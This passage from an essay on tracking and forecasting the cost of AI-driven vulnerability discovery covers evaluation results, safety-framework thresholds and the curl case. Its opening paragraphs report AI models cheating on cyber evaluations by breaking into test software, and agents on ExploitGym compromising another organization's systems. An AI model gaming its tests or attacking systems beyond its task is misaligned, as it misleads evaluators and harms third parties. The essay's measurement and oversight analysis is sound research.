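Outside checkers should examine both whether the flaw is real and how the model found it. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by breaking into the test software can make a difficult search look cheap. OpenAI tested for this by planting tempting targets around some of the hardest tasks in another evaluation, ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

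OpenAI designed that experiment after agents working on ExploitGym compromised another organization's systems, which the company calls the Hugging Face incident. It paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. A live series would give strong models the same kind of work every quarter, so its budget must also cover secure test systems.

### Who already publishes costs?

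System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, usually give only success rates, but Irregular names two that also give costs. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost per trial on CyberGym and the average cost of a successful trial. An update to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

An average cost can hide large differences between flaws. Song reports in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced about 28% of the flaws in CyberGym with one try each and close to 67% with 30. If the model had a 28% chance on every flaw, 30 tries would have been enough for practically all of them. So about a third of the flaws must either cost far more than the average to reproduce or be beyond the model's ability.

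Irregular has also compared the costs of later OpenAI models, beginning with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

| New model | Compared with | What Irregular found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Solved more multi-stage attack scenarios at a lower cost per success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly stronger, with a similar or slightly higher cost per success |
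| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved 86 real-system challenges instead of 34; successful runs were much cheaper at equal token prices |

The cost per success did not fall with every new model. But the three comparisons can't be joined into a series, because the tests differed and the last one covers only successful runs. The assessments of Sol and Astra also describe the change in cost without giving a dollar amount.

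No government or standards body appears to publish the cost per validated finding regularly. AISI comes closest, with its costs for set tasks and simulated networks. It has also tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, notes that most evaluations of AI hacking ability, including those of Mythos Preview, rely mainly on what developers report. IAPS wants the US to fund CAISI's testing and create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to track incidents. Song and colleagues at Berkeley have launched an observatory to monitor AI's hacking abilities continuously, and it could host a cost series.

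One public series measures time instead of money. According to figures that IAPS takes from the Zero Day Clock website, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. If the site groups flaws by disclosure date, its recent averages will be too low and exaggerate the fall, because they can't yet include flaws that will first be exploited years after disclosure.

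### The other stages of an attack

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes tracking AI's effect on the cost of every stage, from studying the target to stealing its data. The researchers would follow the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, which they compare to measuring inflation by following the price of a basket of goods.

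"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws seven typical attack patterns from over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each pattern, it identifies the stages that take attackers the most time, labour or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat against many targets, and presents tests for them. The final step would combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model, giving more weight to common or damaging attacks.

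The published results were success rates rather than costs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 of 50 challenges. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Tracking only the cost of finding flaws would have missed the area where this model helped attackers most.

As with exploit chains, tracking the cost of finding a vulnerability could exaggerate how much cheaper attacks have become. If an attack costs $50,000, including $10,000 to find the vulnerability, making the search ten times cheaper lowers the total by only 18%.

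### What would the number trigger?

Google DeepMind (2025) once used cost to define two danger levels for cyberattacks, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reached one level if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations. It reached the other if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost "by an order of magnitude or more." In the $50,000 example, the whole attack would have to cost $5,000 or less, which cheaper discovery alone could never achieve.

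Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) no longer includes the cost wording. A model now reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google must write a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", also depends on ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and at first planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers.

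Under this definition, it makes no difference whether each exploit costs $100 or $1 million. But even without a new model, a price cut could make an attack affordable for criminals with small budgets, and Google's framework calls for a new assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable.

Irregular suggests basing the limits of a test on what the relevant attackers can afford. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker and the stages where AI would help most. Adding the attacker's budget to each scenario would give it a cost threshold. The amounts and responses below are only illustrations.

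| Cost of a critical flaw that attackers can exploit | Who could now afford one | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100,000 | A large criminal group | Developers give maintainers of widely used software early access |
| Below $10,000 | A small group | Developers require identity checks for security work; governments pay for triage |
| Below $1,000 | One person | Developers hold back releases until outsiders have tested the safeguards; owners of exposed systems install patches within days |

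Testers should act before the measured cost falls to the threshold. Irregular recommends a safety margin because attackers may have better agents or lower costs than the testers. If attackers could plausibly do the work for a third of the measured cost, the response planned for $1,000 should start when the measured cost falls to $3,000. Using the low end of the confidence range also makes sense, because waiting for a precise figure could take longer than the response.

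Who should respond depends on which model finds vulnerabilities most cheaply. Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because if they do, its own release adds less risk. A cost series would quantify that comparison. If people can already find a critical flaw for $900 with an open-weight model, restricting a new model that does it for $800 achieves little. The useful responses would then come from the people who fix and run the software.

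An attack that no model has managed has no cost to compare with a threshold. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) proposes a tripwire for such attacks. AI agents get the source code of current software, without internet access or hints, and try to find a way to run their own code on it remotely. The score is supposed to stay at zero, and Valentine would treat the first success as an incident. The tripwire can signal only that first success. After that, defenders can use the cost to estimate how many attackers could follow.

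### How people could distort the figure

Companies that sell AI vulnerability searches benefit from reporting a low cost. A developer that wants to release a model may prefer a high one, and could easily get it by using a basic scaffold or stopping runs too early. The best safeguard is to use the lowest cost that an outsider can reproduce, whoever first reported it. A developer then can't raise the indicator by testing its own model badly, and a seller's low figure counts only if others can repeat it. This requires testers who don't depend on the companies for access or money. Irregular is a separate company, but it assessed Sol and Astra together with OpenAI.

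Choosing easy targets is another way to get a low figure. Testers can prevent this by drawing programs at random from a published list, as *Revelio* did with its nine projects. They should also announce each campaign's targets and budget before it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that others can tell if a result is never published.

A searcher can also split one flaw into several findings. If a program fails to check the length of a message, and attackers can reach that mistake through five different commands, a fuzzer or an AI agent may produce five crashes. If the search cost $1,000, the cost would be $200 per crash but $1,000 per flaw. Testers can correct the mistake, run all five inputs again and count one finding if every crash disappears. They shouldn't just count patches, because maintainers sometimes fix several unrelated flaws in one patch.

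The hardest objection to publishing a low cost is that it could persuade some people to attempt an attack. Criminals can already work out much of this information by running the models themselves, while a hospital or a volunteer maintainer probably won't, so a public figure should help defenders more. Whoever runs the tracker can limit the remaining harm by waiting until maintainers have released fixes, publishing ranges for broad types of software, and keeping product names and working methods out of the public version.

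The conditions of a test should appear next to its cost, as they did when Thesis9 reported GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 break-in.

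## How can the trend be forecast?

Arranging early access for maintainers or hiring people to triage reports takes months, so whoever has to respond needs an estimate of next year's cost, not just last quarter's. Extending the latest trend is a poor way to get one. Xint's cost for finding one V8 flaw fell tenfold in about two months, and another year at that pace would bring it to four millionths of a dollar. Something will slow the fall long before then, and it is easier to see what if the cost is split into parts:

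Cost per validated finding = (price per token × tokens per run) / validated findings per run + checking cost per validated finding

Suppose tokens cost $2 per million, a run uses 10 million of them, and one run in twenty produces a validated finding. Each validated finding then costs $400 in tokens. If checking a report costs $300 and half the reports are valid, checking adds $600 per validated finding, for a total of $1,000.

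If the token price halves over a year, runs use a third fewer tokens, and each run finds twice as many flaws, the model cost falls sixfold to $67, although no single change more than halves it. The three factors can also push the cost in opposite directions. If flaws become scarcer and each run finds half as many as at the start of the year, the model cost falls only to $267. Tokens per run may also rise, since AISI and Irregular found that recent models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

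### Prices for the same ability

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six general benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were in the most recent year of data, so they may not last.

Those are prices per token, and a cheaper model may need more tokens to do the same job. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the cost per correct answer, which is closer to the expected cost per success. That estimated cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold a year on another, AIME 2024.

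The price trend is different for someone who always buys the newest model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship models showed almost no steady decline. Models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. Epoch AI argues that a newly possible task doesn't stay expensive, because the price of any given ability falls quickly.

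The figure of sixfold a year comes from research on training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level. In their data, ability rises by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation. The best models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computation didn't explain. The computation needed for a fixed level therefore falls each year by a factor of:

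exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure is based on only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the plausible range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training computation.

Cheaper training doesn't make a model cheaper to run by the same factor. If developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, training computation grows with the square of the size. A sixfold saving in training then gives a model about 2.4 times smaller and roughly 2.4 times cheaper per token. Multiplying the sixfold gain by Epoch AI's 40-fold price fall to get 240 would count the same progress twice, because better training methods are one of the reasons prices fall.

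### Doubling times for hacking tasks

General benchmarks may be a poor guide to vulnerability research, which AISI measures more directly. It estimates the longest task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate in November 2025 was that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

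Because the token limit stays the same, doubling the length of the task halves the tokens allowed per hour of expert work. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, that allowance falls 5.9-fold in a year, and if it doubles every 8 months, the allowance falls 2.8-fold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, so at the faster rate a model a year later would manage 94-minute tasks with the same tokens. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, separately found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, which implies a 4.3-fold fall in a year.

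AISI's February estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell from them how far ahead that model is. The tasks also have known solutions, whereas a search of real code may find nothing.

Model names are an unreliable way to date improvements. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested took over AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, in three of ten runs, and a later version did so in six. At the same cost per run, the expected cost per success halved, although the model's name and price had not changed.

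A factor of six per year seems a reasonable middle estimate for the change in model cost on a fixed target. It is close to AISI's 5.9. It also matches Ho and colleagues' figure, but partly by luck, because they measured something else.

### When cheap models catch up

Costs also fall in steps, when a cheaper model becomes able to do what only an expensive one could before. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

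The steps vary widely in size. In AISI's cost comparison, GLM-5.2 was 60% cheaper than a closed model four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 98% cheaper than one five months older. These equal yearly falls of about 15-fold and 9,000-fold, and the second is absurd as a forecast. It makes more sense to estimate the timing and size of the next step. Under AISI's two ranges, a skill that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 would reach open-weight models between April and October 2027.

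AISI warned that the shorter gap didn't show whether open models could repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview. Less than five months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one public test of exploit writing, which is some evidence that open models can. The lag may be longer for complete attacks, since GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on AISI's short tasks but by almost seven on its simulated networks.

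### What if only the model gets cheaper?

The table takes the $1,000 finding and lets the model cost fall sixfold a year, with three assumptions about checking.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $400 | $67 | $11 |
| Total if checking stays at $600 | $1,000 | $667 | $611 |
| Total if checking costs halve each year | $1,000 | $367 | $161 |
| Total if checking also falls sixfold a year | $1,000 | $167 | $28 |

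If checking costs don't change, the total cost falls by 39% in two years, to $611, while the model cost falls by 97%. Checking then makes up 98% of the total. Even if the model cost fell tenfold each year, the total after two years would be $604, so there is little point in refining the forecast of the model cost.

The important unknown is how much of the checking AI can take over. Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl suggests that reproducing a flaw is the easier part to automate. He writes that producing a working demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "just a prompt or two". But he says AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at judging whether a bug is a security problem and how serious it is. If AI took over 80% of the checking at negligible cost and people had to do the rest, the total cost would be at least $120 per finding, however cheap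 tokens became.

Attackers can probably do less checking than defenders, so a fall in model prices would cut attackers' cost per usable flaw by more than defenders' cost per validated finding.

### Easy flaws run out

Each flaw that defenders fix leaves one fewer to find, and the flaws that are easy to find tend to go first. Mythos Preview found only one flaw in curl in May 2026, a minor one, after other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there in 8 to 10 months. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg attributes the low count partly to those earlier searches, which had more and easier bugs to find. People kept finding flaws in curl even after a forecaster could have concluded that few were left.

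| 2026 | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 1 low-severity flaw |
| June | AISLE and others | 18 flaws fixed in one release |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing more to report |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 reports, of which 6 soon became low-severity CVEs |
| 15 September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity flaw |
| 5 November | OSS Scanner | 45 reports, of which 5 were confirmed, all low severity |

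In the spring, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026 (daily.dev, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. One of the flaws fixed in June was 25 years old (Paganini, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, 2026).

The August results are the most useful here. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes a product from Fort's own company, but Stenberg had already publicly posted the other tools' empty results, and curl's maintainers decided which of AISLE's reports counted. So one system can stop finding flaws while another still finds some. Three weeks later, Anthropic's scanner found the worst curl flaw in years. Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose which model the scanner uses, so the improvement could have come from the model, the scaffold or more runs.

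This evidence is still consistent with easy flaws running out. Almost all the flaws found later had low severity, and some may have been in new code, since the project merges about ten changes a day. Nobody has published what these searches cost, so the cost per flaw could have risen severalfold even as the number of flaws found kept growing.

Checking can also cost more per confirmed vulnerability as vulnerabilities become scarcer. In the spring, about 15–16% of the reports curl received proved to be vulnerabilities, compared with only 11% of OSS Scanner's November batch. At $50 per report, the low end of Pesoli and colleagues' range, checking would cost about $320 per confirmed vulnerability at the spring rate and $450 at the November rate. Part of the difference arose because curl had become stricter by November about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability.

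### Why old and current code can show opposite trends

A forecast for live code can start from the cost on a frozen set of old code and allow for the flaws that defenders have removed:

Model cost on live code = model cost on frozen code / share of findable flaws left

Suppose the model cost on frozen code has fallen from $400 to $67 in a year.

| Findable flaws left in live code | Model cost per finding on live code |
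|---|---|
| 100% | $67 |
| 50% | $133 |
| 17% | $400 |
| 5% | $1,333 |

If searching becomes six times cheaper but defenders remove more than five-sixths of the findable flaws, the cost of finding a flaw in live code rises. The formula assumes that the remaining flaws are as easy to find as those already fixed. They are probably harder to find, as with fuzzing, where each new bug can cost twice as much to find as the last. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders remove them, the share of flaws remaining can exceed 100%.

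### Why a line through the published costs is unsafe

The published costs can support almost any trend, depending on which campaigns one picks. The cost falls about 100-fold in ten months if the series runs from DARPA's contest in August 2025 ($4,986 per flaw) through OpenBSD in the spring to depthfirst's FFmpeg search in June 2026 ($48). It rises 25-fold over the same period if the series runs from the ten web applications in August ($1.93) through the OSS-Fuzz projects ($21) to the same FFmpeg search. The targets differed, so neither series measures progress.

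Selective publication can also hide a real trend. In the earlier example, a company publishes only the one successful search out of five, and so announces $500 per finding when the true cost is $2,500. If four searches in five succeed the next year, the true cost falls to $625, but the announced cost is still $500. Selective publication can also show a decline that hasn't happened. If companies announce a cost only when it beats the previous record, the published figures can only go down, even if the typical search costs as much as ever.

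New models launched at higher prices also disrupt the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd takes the fivefold price increase from earlier models to Mythos Preview as a hint that the new model is about five times larger. A forecaster who extrapolated from that increase would have predicted a further rise, but Mythos 5 then came out 60% cheaper.

Even a consistent count can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Stenberg explains that curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July because its maintainers took a month off from handling them. A monthly chart of reports would make discovery appear to collapse in July and recover in August.

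### What happened to the CVE forecast

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many vulnerabilities will enter the CVE catalogue each year. Its February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST revised the forecast in June. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that volume was running more than 46% above the original forecast, which pointed to roughly 66,000 for the year.

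Those figures use different baselines. Although 66,000 is only 11% above 59,427, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, by team member Gamblin (2026), has a monthly table that compares the new projection with a lower February series totaling 43,757. Subtracting the later months leaves 20,292 CVEs for January to April, 46% more than the 13,873 in that series. For the full year, Gamblin projected 65,632, 50% more than the series total.

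The lower series had implied fewer new entries than in 2025, when the catalogue grew by 48,185. It was badly wrong within four months, while the revised total was well inside FIRST's published range. But the top of that range was almost four times the bottom, so it would have been of limited use to anyone deciding how many people to hire.

FIRST has apparently not published a new forecast since February. Trend Micro (2026) cites Gamblin's finding that disclosures in the first half of 2026 were nearly 50% higher than in the same period of 2025. If that pace held all year, the total would be about 72,000, which is still within FIRST's February range.

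Some of the increase came from organizations clearing backlogs rather than from new discoveries, and Gamblin warned that the total could be much lower if GitHub finished adding older advisories to the catalogue. Risk also didn't rise as fast as volume. According to APNIC, the number of flaws with confirmed attacks or a high predicted chance of attack stayed largely flat. A forecast of the cost per finding would be distorted if it counted CVEs, because a surge of backlogged entries would make searching look cheaper.

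### A forecast with ranges

A forecaster can start from one well-documented campaign, give each part of the cost a range, and combine the ranges. The table does this for the $1,000 finding over one year, on live code. The slow and fast rates for model cost are close to the two estimates for mathematics problems, and the slow rate is also close to AISI's older doubling time. The other ranges are guesses.

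| | High-cost case | Middle case | Low-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in model cost on frozen code | 3-fold | 6-fold | 25-fold |
| Findable flaws left in live code | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Model cost on live code | $533 | $133 | $16 |
| Checking cost | $900, as fewer reports hold up | $600 | $200, as AI does two-thirds of it |
| Total | $1,433 | $733 | $216 |

The total could therefore rise by 43% or fall by 78%. On frozen code, the model cost falls in every case, to between $16 and $133, so that forecast is much safer than the one for current software. The three parts are unlikely to all land at the same extreme. A computer can draw a value for each part thousands of times and report the middle 80% of the totals, which will usually be a narrower range. The draws should allow for connections between the parts, since both the model cost and the checking cost may rise when easy flaws run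 out, for example.

The forecaster should decide in advance which observations would change the numbers.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A provider changes its token prices | Recalculate the model cost at once, but leave the estimate of ability alone |
| An open-weight model matches the best closed one in under four months, or takes more than ten | Move the expected date of the next step down in cost |
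| Last year's model, run again on live code, finds far fewer flaws | Lower the share of findable flaws left |
| A new system finds severe flaws in code where the previous one found nothing | Raise that share and widen its range |
| Maintainers confirm a smaller share of reports | Raise the checking cost |
| People spend less time on each confirmed flaw | Lower the checking cost |

One surprisingly good model is a weak reason to change the long-run rate in a forecast. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting when AI progress speeds up raised a false alarm 38% of the time in simulated data with no speed-up. AISI was unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

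Forecasters can also test a method on the past by hiding the latest data and predicting it. When Ho and colleagues did this with data up to September 2024, their forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cutoff. There isn't yet enough history of costs per finding for such a test. Until there is, forecasters could predict costs six months or a year ahead, revise the forecasts each quarter, and publish them alongside the earlier ones, so that readers can see how often the true cost fell inside the predicted range.
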